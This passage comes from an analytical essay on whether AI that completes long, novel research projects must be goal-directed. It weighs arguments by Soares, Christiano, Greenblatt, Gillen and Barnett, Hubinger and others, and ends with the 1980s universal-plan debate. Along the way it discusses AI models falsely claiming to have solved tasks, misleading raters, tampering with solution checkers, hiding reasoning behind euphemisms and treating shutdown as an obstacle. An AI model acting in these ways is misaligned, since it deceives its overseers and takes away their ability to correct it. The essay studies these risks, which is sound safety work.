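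The behavioural claim is close to true by definition, as Soares admits in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, but it covers only the obstacles that the task contains. One commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent plans for winning but does nothing to stop an opponent who flips the board. Cancer research has no such clear boundary, because a funding cut or a sceptical regulator can also be an obstacle. An AI that does the whole project therefore has to steer far more of the world than a chess program. This difference comes from the task's diversity rather than the size of its search space, since chess already has an enormous search space.

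### Why nobody can write the whole plan in advance

In a comment that predates his 2023 post, Soares argued that people can't avoid goal-directed AI in experimental science by asking an AI for a full plan, which they would then check and carry out without its help. He said the plan would be too large to write. What to do after an experiment depends on its result, so the plan would have to branch at every result.

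Suppose a project requires 20 experiments in sequence, each with 5 possible results. A complete plan has 5^20 branches, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A planner that spent one second on each would need about three million years. A reasoner that stays involved throughout the project has to process only the 20 results that occur.

The thinking required is an even bigger problem than the number of branches. Scientists often have to change their concepts after a surprising result. A planner working in advance would have to do this for every possible surprise, including results that would imply physics different from our own. Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan, because the instruction to do some science and think about the results replaces all the branches.

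A simple rule can sometimes replace a full plan that specifies a response to every possible result, as in the Towers of Hanoi. Suppose a project runs 20 experiments, each with five possible results. If only the number of times each result occurred mattered, and not the order, there would be only 10,626 possible situations at the end. Predictable results also make planning easier. If one of the five results has a 90% chance in every experiment, a plan that allows for at most two surprises needs 3,121 branches and covers what happens about 68% of the time. A full plan is therefore impractical only when results are hard to predict and different results call for different responses. Both conditions are much more common in new science than in routine work, so Soares's argument relies on novelty as well as on the size of the search space.

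Readers of his comment debated this using chess, because he had said that no AI could list all its moves at the start of a game. Some thought a perfect book of principles might let a beginner beat even Magnus Carlsen, because a concept such as pressure on the king summarises many positions. Others replied that a beginner can't apply a principle about captures without noticing that a capture is possible. The beginner could instead memorise lines of play in which the opponent's replies are nearly forced. But even if each move in a 40-move line is 98% predictable, the game will follow the whole line only about 45% of the time, and an opponent who suspects a trick can play an unusual move.

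Soares considers what an AI could return if people asked it for a complete plan. It could report that it found none, or run out of time and memory, and either way it would be useless. It could return a plan that involves running a reasoner during the project. People would then have to make sure this reasoner was safe, and Soares doubts that the first good one would have a clean design with easily identifiable goals. Or the AI could ask for observations as they come in and suggest one action at a time. The AI itself would then be steering the project, and calling it an "oracle" wouldn't make it safer. Soares isn't sure that curing cancer leads to this dilemma, but he knows of no "pivotal act" (an action big enough to protect the world from dangerous AI) that avoids it.

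This argument doesn't require the reasoner to be an AI. Scientists already digest their own results, and a reviewer of Soares's post lists keeping humans in the loop as one way to avoid the danger. The drawback is that this is slow, a point Gillen and Barnett make about who decides what an AI should learn next. If a person has to understand the problem well enough to decide, the research can't go much faster than human research, particularly since the person also has to understand the directions that lead nowhere. If the person defers to the AI's suggestions, the AI is in effect deciding for itself.

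### Asking the same system about another outcome

Christiano accepts that an AI may be very good at predicting the results of actions, but he doubts that this shows it wants any of those results. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" If it answers equally well when X is replaced with Y, it may just have a general skill at relating actions to consequences, with the goal coming from whoever asks. Such a system is goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes the goal as an input.

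One commenter replied with Soares's point about unwritable plans, that a single answer at the start isn't enough in a large and chaotic world. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, said that people could ask again whenever something happens. He saw no important difference between asking once and asking many times. In the project with 20 experiments, people would ask 20 times for the best next step given the results so far. They would never need the other branches, and they could switch from X to Y after the seventh result.

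This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a large search space requires a standing goal. But it doesn't refute the behavioural claim, because the people and the system together steer towards X for as long as the questions are about X. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose view is close to Soares's, argued similarly that the whole system counts as wanting X even if people chose X with a prompt and can read the system's reasoning. He treats whether its wants are visible and controllable as a separate question, to discuss once people agree that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting.

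Kokotajlo also thinks the outlook is fairly good if developers can keep an AI's reasoning visible up to human level and beyond. He worries about what happens if they can't. For example, a smarter model, or one with different training, might use euphemisms when it thinks about whether its goals are the ones its developers intended.

Christiano objects that the broad definition makes a weak argument look strong. Under that definition, an AI must want something to do long tasks, but people then add that an AI that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. Christiano is right that the second claim needs its own defence, though Kokotajlo can reply that he never meant the first claim to establish it.

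Christiano also objected to Soares's remark that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without having more wants. Greenblatt thought the language-model agents of 2023 contradicted Soares's main claim. Their long-run goals came from prompts and software that people had written, and he saw no sign that the model, the part nobody understood, had a long-run goal of its own. He thought this arrangement might well last, but said it would not if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and most of an agent's ability came from that.

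Another commenter asked where to draw the boundary of the system. A calculator is a tool even when it is part of a larger system that maximises something, and the same may be true of a language model inside an agent. A further commenter, trying to state the opposing view fairly, wrote that the larger system could still become dangerous. On this view, as problems get harder, people find it efficient to let the system remove more of the obstacles itself, and they may end up with a powerful optimiser without having trained a network to have goals about the world. The commenter doubted that this was inevitable and thought there were many attractive ways to avoid it.

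An AI's ability to switch between outcomes is not evidence against internal goal-directedness. To advise on a fusion power plant without acting in the world, an AI has to anticipate obstacles and revise its design internally, so it may do much the same reasoning as an agent would. One participant in the discussion was worried about question-answering systems for this reason. If a system gives good advice about many different outcomes in unfamiliar situations, the natural explanation is that it represents the outcome named in the question and works out how to bring it about. It may still drop that outcome when it gets the next question.

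### Rating each step instead of the result

Greenblatt's other objection concerns training with process-based feedback, in which a judge rates each step. He imagines an AI that works towards an objective for six months while a person reviews one hour of its actions at a time and rates how much each hour seems to help. No reward depends on whether the project succeeds, whereas outcome-based training would give a single rating at the end. Greenblatt thinks such an AI is far less likely to want the long-run outcome than to want the rater's approval, or something else correlated with that approval.

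Process-based feedback also shrinks the search. In the 50-step example, feedback after every choice meant at most 500 trials, but this assumes that the feedback is correct. In an outcome-oriented task, the judge doesn't know the right steps either. Suppose the judge's preferred option at each step is right 99% of the time, and nobody can undo a mistake. All 50 steps then come out right about 60% of the time. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the figure falls below 8%. Real projects usually allow some mistakes to be corrected, so the failure rate should be lower than this, but it will be high wherever a bad decision looks good for months.

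Step 4 of Gillen and Barnett's argument therefore still holds in a sense, since something has to recognise the actions that lead to success. With process-based feedback, the judge does much of this during training, and the AI learns to imitate the judge's taste. For the AI to outperform the judge at long projects, either the judge has to be better at recognising good actions than at carrying them out, or the AI has to get its extra skill from somewhere else.

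Greenblatt thinks it is at least unclear whether AIs that aim only for local approval must lose a huge amount of performance to achieve long-run outcomes, although one could consistently believe that they must. He adds that training on long-run results is itself very expensive, even when the wait is two hours rather than six months. The reviewer of Soares's post thinks process-based supervision is sound in principle but is sceptical about making it work in practice. None of them offers a measurement, so their disagreement about the performance loss rests mostly on intuition.

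Greenblatt gives corporations as an example of a system that achieves long-run goals even though the components doing the work don't want them. Another commenter objected that employees do want things, since they want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. Greenblatt agreed, but said it was unclear whether any of these wants has to be long-run, and that the time horizon matters a lot for danger. Many companies have a founder or a board that does hold the long-run goal, so the analogy shows only that most components can do without it, not that all of them can.

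A judge's approval is also an outcome that an AI can pursue, and sometimes the easiest way to get it is to mislead the judge. Marius Hobbhahn, who has written about how AI systems might come to deceive their developers, imagines an AI that writes market reports. Human raters reward insight, while a second model penalises invented data. The raters like precise statistics, citations and confident predictions, and the second model catches only obvious inventions, so the AI learns to write claims that sound exact but nobody can verify. Hobbhahn uses the case to show how training against deception can fail, but a judge who rates work hour by hour could be misled in the same way.

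### Training on results and conflicts between goals

Hobbhahn argues more broadly that training AI to get results on hard problems creates conflicts between its goals. Developers want AI to solve valuable, open-ended problems, including research problems, so they will train it to be a competent general problem solver. But they also want it to respect limits, such as not breaking the law or turning off its oversight. Nobody can list all these limits in advance, so the AI has to extrapolate them to new situations. Hobbhahn thinks that almost any goal will conflict with some of these limits at least sometimes.

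He expects the conflict to be one-sided, because every new problem adds pressure to get results while nothing in the world adds similar pressure to respect the limits. He compares the AI to a stock trader whose boss forbids illegal trades but whose bonus depends only on profit. A workshop on the law in the trader's first week won't outweigh years of such bonuses, especially if the most profitable trades are illegal.

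He cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as an early sign of this, because both models, which date from 2025, sometimes claimed to have solved tasks when they hadn't. He believes that intensive reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results outweighed the models' milder training against lying. This fits the behaviour, but a simpler explanation, which requires no conflict between goals, is that the checkers sometimes accepted false claims of success and training therefore rewarded those claims directly.

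Hobbhahn's argument is about what training produces, so it can't show that hard tasks require goal-directedness. It weakens Greenblatt's reassurance about language-model agents, which depended on most of their ability coming from something other than reinforcement learning. But an AI that cuts corners to finish its task may still have no goal beyond that task, just as a trader who would break the law for this year's bonus may not care about the firm's profits after changing jobs.

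Christiano gives a different account of how a lasting goal could arise. He thinks a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that consistently accompanies it. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more competent, but he doesn't think it has much to do with long tasks in particular. If he's right, an AI could acquire a lasting goal from training on thousands of varied short tasks and then pursue it during a six-month project.

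### Which senses of "goal-directed" follow

The table gives a rough judgement of what each property supports after these objections, assuming that the AI does the task reliably.

| Property | Behavioural | Internal | Standing goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome orientation | Strong support, for the length of the task | Little support: the AI may know a procedure, or an outside test may recognise success | None |
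| Large search space | Strong support, at least for the whole system, including any people in it | Some support: the solver needs guidance before the result, but learned rules may provide it | None |

The support in the behavioural column is strong partly because the claim is modest. An AI that people give a new question every hour can satisfy it, and so can a laboratory with a robot and a camera. The support in the internal column would be stronger if people could rule out learned rules and outside judges. Whether they can depends on how unfamiliar the obstacles are.

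Expecting standing goals requires a further premise, which could be that goals have no time limits by default. An AI in training might learn the goal of solving the maths problem it has been given, without any restriction to what happens before the training episode ends. Developers would have to do extra work to make it indifferent to later events, and they may not know how. This is a reason to expect some goals to last longer than intended, but it is far from enough to show that they will persist after a new instruction.

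Soares also expects that by the time an AI can do very hard projects, it will have a general ability to notice obstacles and get round them. He thinks its target will probably be unintended, and compares this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that like good meals and warm nights and invented birth control. If people then try to shut the AI down, it may treat them as one more obstacle. But it would resist for this reason only if it were attached to a particular target, and an AI answering Greenblatt's repeated questions could use the same skill without that attachment.

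*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It takes their concern seriously but finds it less worrying, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. Its main reason is that people don't need to build AIs with long-term consequentialist motivations that remain safe even under extreme optimisation. Gillen and Barnett could accept part of this, since they only require an AI to be consequentialist enough to do hard tasks. They would still doubt that an AI with mostly short-term motivations could deal with months of unfamiliar obstacles. Neither the form of the specification nor the number of possible plans can settle whether it could.

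## Whether novelty and diversity require goal-directed behaviour

Gillen and Barnett rely on diversity and novelty to rule out an AI that succeeds by following procedures it already has. Learned rules of thumb might be enough to win at chess, but the designer of a fusion rocket may have to deal with brittle steel, a late supplier and a broken test rig in the same month. They doubt that any set of ready-made responses could cover such varied problems. They base this on the obstacles an AI has already overcome, the effort of preparing responses in advance, and the need to learn things that training left out.

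### From a hundred obstacles to the next one

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett infer that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing one goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. Many of the subtasks in designing a rocket have the same form: have an idea, build a model to test what is unknown, and refine the design using the data. An AI that can do a huge variety of these subtasks can probably do another of similar difficulty.

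The AI's hundred responses, such as renegotiating a contract, repeating a stress test and redesigning a valve, may have nothing in common except that each helps to get the rocket built. Gillen and Barnett say that the more diverse and novel the obstacles are, the harder it is to define a successful strategy by its steps or by a rule of thumb. The best way to predict how the AI will handle the 101st obstacle is therefore to ask what would get the rocket built. An AI that is best predicted this way is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, so reliable success against diverse obstacles is strong evidence of goal-directedness.

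The induction gets weaker over a whole project. If an AI has overcome all of its first 100 obstacles, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating chances from past successes, gives it a 101/102 chance (about 99%) of overcoming the next one. But its chance of overcoming all of the next hundred is only 101/201 (about 50%). An AI that gets several attempts at most obstacles would do better.

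The formula also assumes that new obstacles resemble the old ones. Gillen and Barnett describe a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from a blow that knocks it to the ground. An observer who watched it recover from a hundred gentle pokes would learn very little about how it would respond to the blow. Gillen and Barnett also think people can model GPT-4 as pursuing outcomes when a task is close to its training, but that this fails relatively often when GPT-4 meets a novel obstacle. The inductive argument therefore works much better for diversity than for novelty, because it is often unclear whether a novel obstacle is of the same kind as the earlier ones.

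The same uncertainty affects the conclusion that matters most for safety. Gillen and Barnett think that an AI able to overcome the obstacles in its task can probably overcome unintended ones too, such as security measures. The skills do overlap, since finding a flaw in a computer system, like a lot of research, requires inferring how something complicated works from limited evidence. But if a developer rewarded an AI for fixing valves and penalised it for every attempt to break into a server, its success with valves would be weak evidence that it would try to break in, even though it would be decent evidence that it could learn to.

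### The cost of preparing for every obstacle

Gillen and Barnett also make an argument about computation, which assumes that every strategy for overcoming an obstacle takes some computation to work out, either in training or later. A developer could try to give the AI a response to every possible obstacle in advance. But if the AI will only ever meet a tiny share of them, working out responses as it meets obstacles takes much less computation.

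Suppose an obstacle has 12 features, such as which part has failed, how urgent the repair is and who could supply a replacement, and each feature can take 4 values. There are then 4^12 possible obstacles, or about 16.8 million, and a project might meet 100 of them. If each response takes an hour of computing, preparing responses to every possible obstacle would take over 1,900 years of computing time, while working out responses only to the obstacles that arise would take 100 hours. Adding a thirteenth feature would quadruple the preparation time without changing the 100 hours.

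This comparison somewhat understates the case for preparation, because a developer trains a model once and then runs many copies of it. About 168,000 projects with 100 obstacles each would need as many responses as the whole table contains. Beyond that point, preparing would take less work, and a popular AI model could easily get that much use. The argument therefore holds only if there are many more possible obstacles, as there surely are in real research. With 20 features instead of 12, there would be more than a trillion.

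Gillen and Barnett have another version of the argument that relies on novelty instead of cost. If an entirely new class of obstacle turns up, an AI with prepared responses has no suitable response, however much computing its developer paid for. An AI that stores its target outcome can at least try to understand the obstacle and find a way round it. This version is the stronger of the two because cheaper computing doesn't weaken it.

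Both versions are good arguments for working out responses at run time, but an AI can do that without working backwards from a goal. In the example, the number of possible obstacles is also 2^24, so 24 well-chosen yes/no tests are enough to identify any of them. A fixed routine that rules out half the remaining possibilities with each test could diagnose a combination of faults that nobody had seen before, and the routine needn't contain any representation of a rocket. Somebody still has to think of the tests and fix the faults, so this is far from a complete alternative to planning, but it shows that there are options between a table of responses and a planner.

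At one point Gillen and Barnett go further and say that an AI that pursues an outcome despite almost any obstacle seems to have to store some description of that outcome, perhaps untidily and in several places. This is plausible, especially for an AI that copes with obstacles unlike anything in its training. Their argument that this saves the work of preparing for every case doesn't establish it, because general routines save that work too.

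### When training favours a learned optimiser

Gillen and Barnett note that their cost argument resembles an earlier one by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their 2019 work on learned optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce an optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective.

Optimisation can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, only one sequence in 10^44 succeeds, so finding one takes about 146 bits. Training can supply these bits by tuning the network's responses in advance, or the network can supply them by searching at run time.

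Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Let P be the total optimisation that training can apply. Let x be the optimisation that the trained network does in each situation it meets, and f(x) the amount of training needed to produce a network that can do this. The rest of the training, P − f(x), goes into tuning responses and has to cover all N situations. The network's own effort doesn't have to be divided, because it goes entirely into the situation at hand. The best choice of x is therefore

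x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x)) / N + x], where f(x) can't exceed P.

Below that limit, if each extra bit of search takes more training than the last, the best x is where f′(x) = N. This means it is worth making the network better at searching until one more bit of search would take N bits of training. The more diverse the environment, the more training an extra bit of search is worth.

To see how this works, take P = 10,000 bits and an invented cost of f(x) = 10x².

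| Situations (N) | Search at run time (bits) | Prior tuning per situation (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 97.5 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 |

With these numbers, once there are more than about 632 situations, it is best to put all of the training into making the network search well. So diversity favours search over tuned responses, but it also reduces the total optimisation per situation, from about 500 bits to about 32. The model doesn't show that 32 bits would be enough to do the task.

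Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. Evolution has to tune plants for a very wide range of conditions, so their behaviour is simple. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimising themselves, using what they perceive at the time, and humans can find good policies in environments their ancestors never met.

The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that the cost of producing a searching network doesn't depend on the number of situations. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that optimisation is a general method that looks much the same in any environment. It also acknowledges that what counts as a separate situation is somewhat vague.

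The most doubtful assumption is that every situation requires a completely different policy. Training a network on one case also changes what it does in similar cases, so it doesn't store its responses one by one. In the example with 12 features, suppose each value of each feature has its own remedy, whatever the other features are. Then 48 rules cover all 16.8 million obstacles. If the right remedy depends on pairs of features, covering them takes 1,056 rules. If we very roughly count each rule as one of the N situations and keep the invented figures for tuning and search, tuning is better with 48 rules and search is better with 1,056.

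The exact numbers are only illustrative. The disagreement depends on whether obstacles in cancer research mostly combine familiar difficulties in ways that a network can extrapolate to, or whether each combination needs its own solution. Learned rules may handle many of the obstacles in the first case, but not in the second. Nobody has measured which is true for any project of that size. A network that succeeds using 48 general rules still steers towards the outcome, so the objection affects only the claim about internal goal-directedness.

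Hubinger and colleagues list conditions other than diversity that favour optimisers. One is a preference for simple programs, because search can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. The route through a maze with 10,000 three-way junctions takes about 2 kilobytes to write down as a list of turns. A path-finding program can be shorter, and it works for every other maze too. Training that favours short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver from a single maze.

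The presence of people may have a similar effect. To predict what people will do, an AI has to reason about how they pursue their aims, and it may be able to reuse that reasoning to pursue aims of its own. This matters for diverse projects because they usually involve suppliers, colleagues and regulators. Memory also helps, because a network that can save intermediate results can search for longer.

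Other conditions make learned optimisers less likely. If training penalises slow answers, it will favour rules of thumb learned in advance over search. If designers build in a search procedure, the network gains less from learning one. And since training improves a network in small steps, it may never produce an optimiser that is useful only once most of its parts are in place. These conditions depend on the training method, so two developers could train for the same diverse task and get systems that work very differently inside.

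All of this is theory. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave no worked examples, partly because it was hard to tell whether a network contained an optimiser. Researchers have since looked for learned planning in game-playing networks.

### Learning what training left out

Novel tasks also require an AI to learn as it works, because nobody can train it in advance on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Gillen and Barnett distinguish learning facts from learning skills. An AI that lacks a fact, such as the value of a physical constant, has to notice the gap and then look the value up or measure it. It may also lack a whole method and have to invent one, as the Manhattan Project scientists did with the Monte Carlo method.

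Discoveries also build on each other. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve cells use ions (charged atoms) to produce electrical impulses. They could do this because somebody had noticed that some squids have extremely large axons, the long fibres that carry these impulses. Experimenters could insert electrodes into an axon that size and measure the voltage across its membrane, which was impossible with smaller cells.

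Gillen and Barnett find the same pattern in mathematics. Newton and Leibniz connected integration with differentiation in the 17th century, but Riemann could not make integration rigorous until the 19th, after other mathematicians had developed the theory of limits. Nobody could have written a complete syllabus for either project at the start.

From this, Gillen and Barnett conclude that the AI will probably have to direct its own learning. This supports goal-directedness because there are endless things to learn, and an AI that chooses well must have some way to judge what would help with the project. An AI that simply studied whatever it predicts badly, out of curiosity, would spend most of its time on facts irrelevant to the project.

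The squid example is weaker support for this than it seems, because the person who first noticed the large axons needn't have been trying to explain nerve impulses. Hodgkin and Huxley only had to recognise that the fact was useful. Scientific communities often work this way, with some people exploring widely and others picking out what they need. A collection of AI systems could perhaps do the same, so that no single system would have to choose everything it learns with the final result in mind.

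People could instead decide what the AI learns next, which is safer but slow because they have to understand the problem themselves. Gillen and Barnett add that people would have to know which skills the AI lacks, and that some skills look useful only in hindsight. Teachers have a similar difficulty explaining to students why mathematics will be useful.

A person who mostly lets the AI decide what to learn could still refuse obviously harmful requests, such as one to learn how to hide its activity. This would be a real safeguard, though a weak one in a field the person doesn't understand.

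### A four-hour task every eight minutes

Gillen and Barnett work out how often a researcher would have to direct their four-hour research assistant. They assume that the assistant speeds up research 30-fold, so that a year of research takes less than two weeks, and that the researcher works 12 hours a day. Each day must then produce 360 hours of ordinary work, which takes 90 four-hour requests. The researcher would therefore have to set a new task every 8 minutes.

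The length of the working day cancels out, so the time per request is just the length of the task divided by the speed-up:

240 minutes / 30 = 8 minutes.

At 30 times the normal speed, the researcher has eight minutes per request to read the last result, understand it and decide what to do next. A 3-fold speed-up would allow 80 minutes, which might be enough for proper checking. Hiring ten people to supervise each assistant would also allow 80 minutes per request at full speed, but each person would see only a tenth of the work and they would have to keep each other informed. So the argument against close supervision is strong at 30 times the normal speed but much weaker for a slower, better-staffed project.

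Some of the requests would also let the assistant make decisions about the direction of the research. The researcher might ask for a summary because they don't have time to read the full result, or ask the assistant to suggest tasks for other AIs. In both cases, what the researcher sees depends on what the assistant includes.

If people wiped the assistant's memory after every four-hour request, it would have to spend each one catching up. Gillen and Barnett compare the assistant to a Manhattan Project scientist, who couldn't have caught up with the research and done anything useful in four hours. Some work also can't be divided into pieces that make sense separately. If a proof takes 12 hours, a researcher may not be able to tell after four whether the assistant is making progress.

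The comparison with a human scientist is not entirely fair, since an AI can read a long set of notes in minutes and spend the rest of its four hours on new work. People can also inspect the notes, although 8 minutes is very little time to do so. But notes are a poor substitute for a skill that takes practice. They would also preserve a project's aim across resets, so the assistant and its notes together could pursue one outcome for months, even though the assistant by itself would need no goal lasting longer than four hours.

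### Dividing the work among narrow services

A project with diverse tasks may not need a single AI that can do all of them. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited kind of task, that together could do everything people expect from a single general AI. Hubinger and colleagues mention this approach as a possible way to make learned optimisers less likely, because each system would train on a restricted set of tasks.

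In the 12-feature example, if three services each dealt with 4 of the features, each would face only 4^4, or 256, kinds of obstacle. But this works only if someone can combine their answers without further thought. Suppose one service negotiates the price of steel, another tests samples and a third designs the engine. If the samples turn out to be brittle, someone has to decide whether to renegotiate, change supplier or alter the design to work with weaker steel. None of the three services can make this decision, because it requires comparing the consequences for the whole rocket.

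People could make these decisions, but the project would then face the same limit as the four-hour assistant. A further service could recommend decisions instead, but a service that did this well would be close to the goal-directed planner that the division was meant to avoid. Even so, a planner with no direct access to the laboratory would be easier to supervise than one agent that does everything.

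Gillen and Barnett also argue that once an AI removes one bottleneck in a diverse task, the next one determines the speed. The 1/h limit on speed-ups applies here too, with h as the share of the work that no service covers. A large speed-up therefore requires AI to handle nearly every kind of bottleneck, including unexpected ones for which no service exists. Drexler's answer is that developing new services can itself be a service. That may work, but something then has to notice that a new service is needed.

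Gillen and Barnett cite a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen for the point about bottlenecks. The essay is still the standard reply to proposals for tool-like AI. Branwen gives two reasons why AIs that act will tend to displace AIs that only advise. First, a person who has to approve each step slows the system down, so competitors who remove the person will gain an advantage. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that can't.

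Branwen's point about learning supports Gillen and Barnett's argument from novelty, because both concern the value of choosing what to learn. But it shows only that agents do hard tasks faster or more cheaply, not that the tasks are impossible without them. People could still use services if they were willing to accept the delay, or agreed with their competitors to accept it. Also, choosing data well requires only the goal of learning efficiently, which an AI could have without caring whether anyone ever builds the rocket.

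### Other wants and shorter goals

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepts much of the argument so far. In his review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he points out that someone worried about AI may be relieved that language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own, while an investor who wants an AI that can found and run companies will see this as a defect that engineers should fix. If engineers do fix it, the worried person will no longer have that reason for relief.

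Byrnes denies that this leads inevitably to disaster. An AI, like a person, can want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and if its desire for integrity is strong enough, that desire will prevail when the two conflict. He also thinks it is possible in principle to build an AI that behaves like a goal-directed system during its task but doesn't betray people in pursuit of its goal when it gets the chance. Neither possibility makes the AI less able to deal with diverse obstacles, except where the only way past an obstacle is dishonest.

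Gillen and Barnett would reply that training may produce something that only resembles integrity. They imagine developers training an AI to make money legally and ethically, and punishing it when it tries to steal from bank accounts. The AI might come to want to make money honestly, or it might just want to make money and have a separate mechanism that rejects actions that look like stealing. Both versions behave identically in training, but the second might later hire other people to do the illegal work. Gillen and Barnett compare this mechanism to the fear of heights, which people look for ways to overcome when it gets in the way of something they want.

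The AI that Byrnes describes would have no reason to look for such loopholes, since hiring a thief would conflict with something it wants. His disagreement with Gillen and Barnett is therefore about whether developers can reliably produce that kind of AI. Both sides can agree that a hard task requires the AI to pursue an outcome, and the four properties don't determine what else it wants.

The critic who offered a bet about AI-written novels doubts that long tasks require goal-directedness across situations. He expects most of the agency in real systems to come from the surrounding software, which repeatedly tells the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out and review the result. Another commenter on Soares's post calls a model "goal agnostic" if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to contain a powerful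 optimiser that resists correction. He thinks models trained only to predict varied text come close to this. He excludes systems that learn from rare and distant rewards, so his reassurance may not cover agents that get much of their ability from such training.

Diversity makes it harder to say what counts as goal-directedness across situations. Someone building a rocket has to keep the same aim while negotiating, writing code and testing steel, and so must an AI system that does the whole project. But the software could keep the system on that aim by showing the model a sentence from a file at every step. A standing goal would have to persist even if somebody replaced the sentence, and the argument from diversity does not show that the system's aim would.

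### From goals to true beliefs

Gillen stands by the argument but would now present it differently. In a later comment on his report with Barnett, he says he now usually focuses on the need for true beliefs in certain kinds of task, rather than for certain kinds of goal. He considers the two versions ultimately the same, but finds that people read too much into the one about goals. He also thinks he and Barnett tried too hard to convince readers who don't believe that trained AIs have goals or that intelligent behaviour requires them.

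The new version is easier to defend. An AI that wrongly believes its steel is sound will build a rocket that fails, regardless of what the AI wants. The more novel and diverse the obstacles are, the more true beliefs it needs, and the more of them it has to acquire during the project. A critic can accept all this without accepting any claim about what the AI wants.

For the same reason, it is doubtful that the two versions are equivalent. An accurate map of a city contains many truths but has no goals. Inferring goal-directed behaviour from true beliefs requires assuming that the AI also uses its beliefs to choose actions and decides which beliefs to acquire based on what the project needs. Those assumptions are reasonable for an AI that does a whole project by itself, but much less so for one that answers questions while people or other programs choose the actions.

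True beliefs can also remove accidental safeguards, which is probably why Gillen finds them so important. He and Barnett imagine developers training an AI on difficult puzzles and penalising it for tampering with the program that checks its solutions. The AI might learn not to want to tamper, or it might learn the false belief that tampering doesn't work, and it would behave the same way in training in both cases. But an AI doing novel science has to keep testing and correcting its beliefs, so it may eventually discover that tampering works and start tampering, even though its goal hasn't changed.

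In the same comment, Gillen says that people should think of a very capable AI as a system that learns and grows, in ways that depend on details its training doesn't settle. This may be the most important consequence of novelty. An AI's behaviour before a project may accurately show what it will pursue given its beliefs at the time, but the project will change those beliefs. A more precise question is how much an AI must know about the world to succeed at many different goals, and researchers have proved theorems about it.

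## What has been proved about agents that succeed at many goals

In the 1980s, AI researchers had an early version of this debate, over whether a machine has to reason while it acts or whether its designer can work out every response beforehand. Their arguments were mostly about storage. More recent theorems show how much an observer could learn about the world from the choices of an agent that succeeds at many goals.

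### A response for every situation

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed giving robots in unpredictable surroundings a "universal plan", which specifies an action for every situation the robot might meet. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby knocks them down. An ordinary plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it can fail as soon as the baby moves a block. A robot with a universal plan looks at the blocks after every step and takes the action the plan specifies for what it sees.

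Two years later, Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that most universal plans are too large to store. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that each report yes or no, and every combination of readings is possible, so it can meet 2^*n* situations. If it has *a* possible actions and can combine them freely, there are (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) different universal plans. But there are at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) ways to wire a circuit of *g* logic gates. There are far fewer small circuits than plans, so most universal plans need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

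If a robot has 20 sensors and only decides whether to act, its circuits need about 31,000 gates before there are as many possible circuits as plans. With 40 sensors, they need about 15 billion. Simplifying the robot's actions doesn't help much, since these figures already assume the simplest possible choice.

Ginsberg accepted that a designer can prepare for all the reasonably likely situations. He also thought an approximate universal plan would suit an activity like playing a video game, but he objected to relying on one for tasks that require thought. For example, if the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice might depend on whose baby it is. He concluded that a machine has to do some of its reasoning after it sees the situation.

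Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have a lot of structure. Ginsberg's argument would also imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg had used the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", so Chapman spent a day writing a program, Blockhead, that solves a harder version. He demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements. The part of the program that makes decisions has 152 gates and no model of the world.

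Blockhead copies a stack of blocks by keeping a few markers on its image of the scene. It marks the bottom block of the stack, finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and puts the block in place. Then it moves the first marker up by one block and repeats the routine. The routine doesn't require the positions of the other blocks, so Blockhead can treat nearly all of the 10^56 arrangements alike.

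The count of 152 gates excludes the visual system, which Chapman simplified by giving it direct access to the data about the blocks. He also conceded that Pengi, an earlier program with the same architecture, couldn't handle some kinds of new situations, and that many tasks require people to plan.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as a way to save time by using more memory, with one stored reaction for a whole class of situations. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that cover every situation from those that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. A robot with the second kind still needs a way to act in situations its plan doesn't cover.

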